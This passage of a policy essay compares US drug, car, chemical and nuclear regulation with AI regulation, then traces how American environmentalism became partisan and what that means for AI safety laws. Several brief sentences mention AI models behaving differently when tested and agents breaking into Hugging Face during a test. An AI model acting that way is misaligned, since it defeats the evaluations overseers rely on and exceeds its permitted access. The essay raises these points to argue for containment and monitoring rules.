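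The original law's one clear success was with PCBs, whose levels in people and wildlife have fallen a great deal since Congress banned them by name. We can't calculate how much harm the law's weakness caused through the thousands of chemicals the EPA never tested, because that would require the missing tests.

### Nuclear power: strict rules and a dirtier alternative

The US government began regulating nuclear power while trying to expand the industry. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, one commission both promoted reactors and licensed them. A company needed a permit to build a reactor and then a licence to run it. By the early 1970s local opponents and environmental groups were fighting these applications, and critics argued that the commission could not strictly regulate an industry it promoted. Congress split the commission in 1974 and gave responsibility for safety to the new Nuclear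 Regulatory Commission. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, the agency required better training, control rooms and emergency plans.

Nuclear regulation has had good results on accidents. No member of the American public is known to have died from radiation released by a commercial reactor, and emergency shutdowns became much rarer after the early 1980s. The results for building reactors were poor, because utilities cancelled every one they had ordered between 1974 and 1978 and then ordered no more for decades.

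How much of this regulators caused is disputed. Rules changed while reactors were under construction, and builders had to tear out finished work. But orders had dried up before Three Mile Island, because demand for electricity was growing more slowly than utilities had expected and high interest rates made every delay expensive. *Historical Construction Costs of Global Nuclear Power Reactors* (Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus, 2016) found that costs rose much less steeply in several other countries and fell in South Korea. This is evidence that reactors need not become more expensive, but it doesn't show why American costs rose so much, because those countries differed in their designs and utilities as well as their rules. *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (Eash-Gates and colleagues, 2020) attributed only part of the rise in the cost of American containment buildings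 to safety regulation. Falling productivity on building sites was another large cause.

Whatever stopped the reactors, coal supplied much of the electricity people still wanted. When two nuclear plants in the Tennessee Valley shut down in 1985 over safety concerns, coal plants made up most of the lost output. Babies in the most polluted counties had lower birth weights afterwards (Severnini, 2017).

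Germany closed eight of its 17 reactors in 2011, after the Fukushima accident in Japan, and the last three in 2023. *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, by Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha, estimated how each power plant would have run if the reactors had stayed open. Coal and imports replaced most of the lost electricity. An early version of the paper, from 2019, estimated that the phase-out caused about 1,100 extra deaths a year from air pollution. Nuclear accidents would have had to kill an average of 11,000 people every ten years to match that.

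The figure depends on models of pollution and health, and on which plants replaced the reactors. German coal use fell overall in this period as wind and solar power grew, so the comparison is with a Germany that kept its reactors and could have closed coal plants faster. The German study measures what can happen when a country chooses to give up nuclear power. It does not measure the effect of American regulation, which licensed reactors strictly but did not abolish them.

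Federal law prevents American states from setting their own standards for radiation safety, but in 1976 California suspended approval of new reactors until there was a way to dispose of their waste. The Supreme Court upheld the suspension in 1983 because California had given an economic reason for it. If federal law preempts state regulation of AI, opponents of AI could try to get states to suspend approval of new data centres on economic grounds.

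### What separated useful rules from weak or harmful ones

| | Drugs | Cars | Chemicals (1976 law) | Nuclear power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defined hazard | Unsafe or useless medicines | Injuries to people inside the car | "Unreasonable risk" from any of 62,000 substances | Release of radiation |
| Measurable standard | Controlled trials | Crash and equipment tests | None for most substances | Detailed engineering rules; numerical safety goals only from 1986 |
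| Technical staff | Medical officers and outside advisers | Engineers and national crash data | Scientists with too little data | Large expert staff |
| Authority before sale | Approval of each drug | Standards, with self-certification | Brief review of new chemicals only | Permit to build and licence to operate |
| Attention to substitutes | Little attention to drugs that never arrived | Less pressing, since people could still buy cars | Required by the court, which used it against the rule | Little weight on deaths from coal |

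Cars have the best measured results, although their regulator, NHTSA, had less authority over products before sale than the regulators of drugs or reactors. This may be because a manufacturer could read the standard, crash a car and know whether the car had passed. NHTSA could then compare deaths in cars with and without a given safety device. Authority to block a product matters more when customers can't judge it and one bad product can do enormous harm, as with thalidomide.

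Defining a specific hazard in a law seems to help even when the rest of the law is weak. The chemicals law worked on PCBs, which it named, but largely failed on the thousands of substances it left to the EPA's judgement. Technical staff are necessary but not sufficient, since the EPA had good scientists but the law left them with too little evidence.

A regulator that ignores what people will use instead may cause more deaths than it prevents, as Germany probably did. But a regulator that must analyse every alternative first may never finish a rule, which is roughly what happened with asbestos. A sensible compromise is to require regulators to estimate the main substitute's dangers, but not to prove that no milder rule would be enough.

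None of these conditions follows from a general wish for more regulation. Public pressure helped pass all four laws, but the quality of the rules depended on details that few voters knew about. The state laws on frontier AI define their hazard fairly well but set no measurable standard, because each company writes the framework it must follow.

### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Drug and car regulators learned mostly from harm that had already happened. A poisonous medicine led to the 1938 drug law, and thalidomide led to the 1962 one. NHTSA needed data from many thousands of fatal crashes to estimate that air bags cut a belted driver's risk in a head-on crash by a quarter. Regulators could learn about many harms from AI, such as fraud or biased hiring, in the same way. But if AI caused an irreversible loss of human control, people could not use what they had learned to pass a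 better law afterwards.

Even for a catastrophe that humanity would survive, results may come too late to guide policy. Suppose there is a 0.1% chance each year of an AI accident that kills a million people, and a law halves it. The law saves 500 lives a year on average, which would justify considerable expense. Yet the chance of 20 years with no accident is 98% without the law and 99% with it. An economist who evaluated the law after 20 years, using a method like Peltzman's, would almost certainly find many compliance costs and no lives saved, and so would condemn the law even if it was excellent.

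Nuclear regulation is the closest of the four cases to regulating catastrophic AI risk, because it also aims to prevent rare disasters. Nuclear regulators study near misses and calculate how combinations of small failures could lead to a large one. They learned a great deal from Three Mile Island, which harmed few people, if any. AI regulators could learn in the same way from incidents like the break-in at Hugging Face, provided that companies have to report them. But engineers understand reactors well enough to list most of the ways they can fail, and nobody can yet do that for a frontier model. A model might also behave differently when it detects that it is being tested.

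A standard for AI is harder to write than a standard for seat belts. A crash test measures the property that matters, at least roughly, and a car doesn't crash differently because it is in a laboratory. An AI model may behave differently when it is tested, and it may pass a test for dangerous capabilities only because the testers didn't find the right way to elicit them. Developers can also improve a model after release by giving it better tools, whereas a car or a pill stays much as it was when the regulator examined it.

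Recalls are less dependable for AI too. A company can withdraw a drug from pharmacies or switch off a model that it runs on its own computers, but once it has published a model's weights, anyone can keep a copy. Regulators also have less time, because frontier developers release new models every few months, while the EPA spent ten years on its asbestos rule.

AI is easier to regulate than chemicals in one way, because only a handful of companies build frontier models, while the EPA faced 62,000 chemicals. Inspectors could realistically examine every frontier model before release.

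Rules that apply only at release might still come too late, as the case of thalidomide suggests. The 1938 law regulated the sale of drugs, but 20,000 Americans were already taking thalidomide as part of a supposed experiment. Congress closed this gap by regulating drug experiments. Similarly, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, and one of the models involved had not been released. Closing the gap for AI would mean rules on how companies contain and monitor a model from the start of training.

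## What happened when environmental protection became one party's issue

Congress passed the Clean Air Act in 1970 with only one vote against it, but passed the country's largest climate law in 2022 without any Republican votes. Jeffrey Heninger studied this change in *Why Did Environmentalism Become Partisan?*, a 2024 report for AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI. His short summary, *Environmentalism's Partisanship*, attributes the split to the choices of particular people rather than to ideology, and concludes that partisanship made the environmental movement less effective. If he is right, people who fear an AI catastrophe should hope titotal's forecast is wrong.

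### How the gap opened

The General Social Survey asks Americans whether the country spends too little on the environment. McCright, Xiao and Dunlap (2014) analysed the answers from 1974 to 2012, and Heninger relies heavily on their results. In the 1970s Democrats were about 10 percentage points more likely than Republicans to answer "too little". The gap closed during the 1980s, and by 1990 more than 70% of each party's supporters gave that answer. That share then stayed roughly level among Democrats but fell steeply among Republicans.

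The parties moved even further apart on climate change. Gallup asked people whether global warming would seriously threaten their own way of life, and the gap between the parties' supporters grew from 15 points in 1997 to more than 50 in 2021.

Most other rich countries are less divided over climate change than the United States. In 2021 Pew asked people in 17 rich countries whether they would change how they live and work to help limit it. The gap between left and right was almost twice as large in the United States as in any other country. There was no significant gap in seven countries, including France and South Korea, where politics is otherwise about as partisan as in the United States. Heninger concludes that environmentalism doesn't have to be partisan, though he accepts that it is more likely to lean left than right. So an issue can be a "natural fit" for the left, in titotal's phrase,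 without dividing a country very much.

### Alliances and defeats

Ronald Reagan and Margaret Thatcher generally wanted less regulation, yet both supported international action on the environment, including the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty restricting chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Heninger takes this as evidence that people who believe in small government don't inevitably oppose environmental rules. But Reagan's support was not assured. According to the National Security Archive's *Ronald Reagan Climate Hero* (2024), his interior secretary and officials from several departments had "serious doubts" about how the State Department and the EPA were leading on the treaty.

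Heninger traces the later split to a series of alliances and defeats:

- In the 1980s Al Gore, then a Democratic congressman, led hearings against Reagan's cuts to climate research, and climate scientists and environmentalists began to work closely with Democrats.
- In 1989 fossil-fuel and manufacturing companies founded the Global Climate Coalition, which spent tens of millions of dollars opposing climate policy.
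- In 1992 Bill Clinton chose Gore as his running mate, and groups such as the Sierra Club, which had mostly stayed out of party politics, endorsed them.
- In 1993 Clinton proposed a tax on energy that exempted solar and wind power but not nuclear. It was very unpopular, he gave it up, and Republicans won the House the next year, partly by campaigning against it.
- In 1997 Gore helped to rescue the Kyoto Protocol, a treaty that limited greenhouse gases from rich countries only. The Senate had already rejected such terms, and Clinton never asked it to ratify the treaty.

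Heninger thinks environmentalists missed an opportunity in the early 1990s to seek Republican allies as well as Democratic ones. Most conservative think tanks had no public position on climate change then, but environmentalists left fossil-fuel companies to win over conservatives unopposed.

Surveys before and after Clinton's campaign for the Kyoto Protocol fit the idea that voters follow party cues. Overall opinion hardly changed, but strong Democrats moved towards the administration's policy and strong Republicans away from it. In *Party Cues in the News*, the political scientists Merkley and Stecula found that Republican scepticism about climate change grew in response to signals from Democratic politicians in the news. If the same happens with AI, a Democrat who campaigns loudly for audits of frontier models could turn some Republican voters against the audits.

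### Fifty years of votes

The table compares Heninger's account with the votes in Congress. The early totals come from the Congressional Record (1970), the Natural Resources Council of Maine and Voteview's *100th Congress > Senate > Vote 467*. The party splits come from ProPublica's *Senate Vote 55* for 1990, the names listed in the U.S. Senate's *Roll Call Vote 105th Congress* (1997), and ProPublica's *House Vote 477* for 2009. Good Morning America and Fortune (2022) reported the party-line votes of 2022.

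| Measure | Chamber | Result | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean Air Act, 1970 | Senate | 73–0 | None against | None against |
| Same | House | 374–1 | At most one against | At most one against |
| Montreal Protocol, 1988 | Senate | 83–0 | None against | None against |
| Clean Air Act amendments, 1990 | Senate | 89–11 | 50–5 | 39–6 |
| Resolution on the terms of Kyoto, 1997 | Senate | 95–0 | 41–0 | 54–0 |
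| Climate bill, 2009 | House | 219–212 | 211–44 | 8–168 |
| Inflation Reduction Act, 2022 | Senate | 51–50 | 50–0, and the vice-president | 0–50 |
| Same | House | 220–207 | 220–0 | 0–207 |

In 1990, 87% of Republican senators voted for stricter rules on air pollution. In 2009, fewer than 5% of House Republicans voted for the climate bill.

The unanimity of 1970 came partly from rivalry. Neither party was identified with environmental protection, so each had a reason to try to outdo the other. Senator Edmund Muskie, a likely Democratic candidate for president, was nicknamed "Mr. Clean" for fighting pollution. Salon's *Nixon's environmental bandwagon* (2016) describes how President Nixon, a Republican, set out to look even greener. Nixon considered vetoing the final bill because of Muskie's tough requirements for carmakers, but Legal Planet (2020) reports that aides persuaded him to sign it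 and seek amendments later.

Votes on final passage also exaggerate how much the parties agreed. The Los Angeles Times' *New Clean Air Act Passed by House After 10 Years* (1990) called the 1990 amendments one of the most bitter legislative struggles of the decade, even though the House passed them 401 to 25. The League of Conservation Voters' *LCV Scorecard 1990* (1990) rated members of Congress on how often they took the environmental side. Democrats averaged 65% in the Senate and 68% in the House, while Republicans averaged 32% and 40%. An advocacy group tends to score contested votes, so these figures probably exaggerate the disagreement. Even so, the parties' politicians were already far apart in 1990, when their voters hardly differed. Heninger acknowledges an earlier gap in Congress but thinks it widened abruptly in the 1990s.

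The 1997 Senate vote fits his account less well. No senator from either party voted against the non-binding resolution, which opposed any climate treaty that exempted developing countries or would seriously harm the American economy. Neither party would vote for a climate policy once it would cost money, so Republicans did not abandon one that both parties had been ready to pass.

Heninger also counted major environmental laws and amendments since 1945 and found that most date from the 1960s to the 1980s. Partisanship may not explain all of the decline since then. Congress had built the main framework by 1990, and his lists concentrate on laws that the EPA administers, so they would probably miss a climate law that works through taxes. Some measures still passed with support from both parties, such as the 2016 rewrite of the chemicals law. In September 2022, weeks after the Inflation Reduction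 Act, the Senate voted 69 to 27 to ratify a treaty restricting the potent greenhouse gases used in air conditioners, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *US ratifies global phase out of HFCs*. At least 19 Republicans must have voted for it. Manufacturers wanted both measures, which suggests that industry support can matter more than whether an issue is considered environmental.

### Was the split avoidable?

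*A Review of "Why Did Environmentalism Become Partisan?"*, written as if to reject Heninger's report from an academic conference, finds little evidence that environmentalists could have prevented the split. It objects that he rules out other explanations and then assumes his own must be correct, and that he seems to think the movement could have "magicked up a Republican Al Gore". The review suggests that environmentalists and fossil-fuel companies were bound to clash once governments proposed policies that would seriously cut the companies' profits, and that each side was powerful enough to find a party to back it.

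The 2009 vote gives this some support. Inside Climate News' *U.S. Climate Bill Squeaks Through the House* reports that the 44 Democrats who opposed the bill largely reflected the concerns of farming and coal-dependent regions, while the eight Republicans who supported it came mainly from coastal states. The international comparison is also weaker than it looks, because all but Britain of the seven countries without a significant gap import nearly all their oil and so have no large domestic oil industry to take a side.

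Cost alone doesn't explain the split. The Oil & Gas Journal's *Senate Passes Clean Air Act Amendments* (1990) gives the administration's estimate that the Senate's bill would cost $20 billion a year, on top of the $33 billion the country was already spending. Most Republican senators voted for it anyway. Who pays and whether they can adapt may matter more. A power company could clean its smoke and keep burning coal, but a serious climate policy means selling less coal.

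General polarisation can't be the whole explanation either, because the gap on the environment grew larger than the gap on most other issues. Heninger compared 14 countries and found no correlation between how partisan they were overall and how divided they were on climate. With so few countries, though, a correlation would have to exceed about 0.53 to be statistically significant, so he could have missed a moderate one. Voters changing parties might explain part of the split, but that alone would not have reduced total support for environmental spending, which fell.

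The political scientist David Karol, in *Red, Green, and Blue* (2019), attributes the divide to the groups tied to each party. Environmental organisations grew close to the Democrats, the industries they opposed grew close to the Republicans, and politicians adjusted to keep their allies. This is compatible with much of Heninger's history, but it makes the outcome look harder to avoid. Some conflict over fossil fuels was probably coming whatever environmentalists did, although better choices might have made it smaller or later. When a reader doubted that history could prove what might have been, Heninger replied in *Environmentalism in the United States Is Unusually Partisan* that comparing countries and periods can help even though it isn't proof, which seems a fair description of his evidence.

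### A large law that lasted three years

The Inflation Reduction Act is the best argument for letting one party own an issue. In 2009 Democrats had nearly 60 senators, but the climate bill never reached a Senate vote. In 2022 they had 50 and passed a climate law. By then they were united, and they used budget reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass bills on taxes, spending and debt by a simple majority, as Ballotpedia's *Inflation Reduction Act of 2022* explains. In exchange, they had to accept a narrower law. It mostly subsidized the use of clean energy rather than limiting pollution, and the League of Conservation Voters' *Transformational Climate Investments (Inflation Reduction Act)* notes that it even required new sales of oil and gas leases.

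Shortly before the Senate's final votes, Democratic leader Chuck Schumer said he was confident the Act would "endure", Fortune (2022) reports. On 4 July 2025, less than three years after Biden signed the Act, Trump signed a law that removed much of it. Republicans passed that law using the same procedure as the Democrats and by almost the same margin, 51 to 50 in the Senate and 218 to 214 in the House, according to Ballotpedia's *One Big Beautiful Bill Act*.

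The Congressional Research Service's *IRA Tax Credit Repeal in the FY2025 Reconciliation Law* (2025) describes how the law changed the Inflation Reduction Act's tax credits. Buyers of electric cars lost their credits after September 2025, and households lost theirs for solar panels and insulation at the end of that year. New wind and solar plants could get the main electricity credits only if they began construction by 4 July 2026 or began producing power before 2028. However, the law kept the credit for nuclear plants, raised subsidies for some carbon capture, and extended the clean fuel credit by two years. Official estimates imply that its changes to the electricity and manufacturing credits together would save about half as much as full repeal. This comparison is rough because the two sets of estimates come from different years and use different methods.

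Latitude Media's *The clean energy takeaways of the reconciliation bill* reports that the Biden administration had assumed clean-energy jobs in Republican districts would protect the Inflation Reduction Act. Thirteen House Republicans wrote to the Senate that they were "deeply concerned" about some of the cuts, according to ESG Dive. But only two Republicans voted against the final bill, and two more would have been enough to defeat it. Energy was an afterthought in the House debate that May, behind taxes and health care (Inside Climate News' *House Republicans Have Passed a Bill to Gut the IRA*). A member who liked the clean-energy credits would have had to vote against most of the party's programme to save them.

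The Clean Air Act of 1970, by contrast, is still the foundation of American air pollution law. Support from both parties when it passed may have helped it last. Its form also helped, because repealing a regulatory law normally takes 60 votes in the Senate, while repealing a tax credit takes 51. Laws passed by one party can also survive. No Republican voted for Barack Obama's health care law in 2010, and Republicans narrowly failed to repeal it in 2017, when millions of people depended on it.

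### What a party could do for AI safety

The environmental record suggests that if one party made catastrophic AI risk its issue, it would act faster while in power, but its opponents would later undo some of its work. Presidents have reversed environmental policy even more quickly than Congress has. Obama negotiated the Paris climate agreement, Trump withdrew from it, Biden rejoined, and Trump withdrew again.

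Democrats subsidised clean energy through reconciliation, but they probably could not use it to require audits or licences for frontier AI, because it is for budget measures. They would need 60 Senate votes, which makes such a law harder to pass but also harder to repeal. Repealing it would do more damage than ending a clean energy subsidy, because a wind farm keeps producing electricity afterwards, while an audit requirement protects people only while it is in force. A safety law would also have few defenders like the patients who depended on Obama's health law, because nobody can identify the people it has saved.

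Whether speed or durability matters more depends on when the danger comes. Suppose a one-party law passes immediately and halves the risk of catastrophe but lasts only three years, while a cross-party law takes four years to pass, cuts the risk by a quarter and lasts for 20 years. If the risk is a steady 0.4% a year, the one-party law prevents about 0.6 percentage points of risk and the cross-party law about 2. But if the risk is 1% in each of the next three years and negligible after that, the one-party law prevents 1.5 points and the cross-party law prevents none. People who expect dangerous AI very soon therefore have a better reason to accept a partisan law than environmentalists had. Partisan laws are also less likely to be repealed in states that one party reliably controls, such as California, though federal law could still preempt them.

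Heninger's main advice to AI advocates in AI Impacts' *Advice for Activists from the History of Environmentalism* is to make allies in both parties, and to keep trying after a split begins, because the split can always get worse. He also advises them not to propose flawed bills that lose, to stay out of unrelated causes, and to be honest about uncertainty. He cautions that much of this is personal opinion and that it is risky to learn too much from one movement, and says that fossil-fuel companies deserve more blame than environmentalists.

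Some of the advice relies on hindsight. The energy tax and Kyoto look like mistakes because they failed, but as the critical review notes, they may have been reasonable gambles. The environmental case also gives little support to the warning against adopting unrelated causes, since Heninger concedes in the report that it is unclear how far environmental groups had taken up social justice when the split began.

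Heninger also recommends working on local issues, because they produce unusual alliances across party lines. For AI the obvious local issue is data centres, but people can agree about those without having any view on frontier models. His advice to keep working with both parties has held up better. In 2024 he compared AI safety to climate change in the 1980s, before the parties divided over it. By mid-2026 members of Congress already differed sharply in their general attitudes to AI, but many Republicans in New York and Illinois had voted for frontier safety bills. Environmentalists had similar Republican allies in 1990 and lost most of them over the next two decades.
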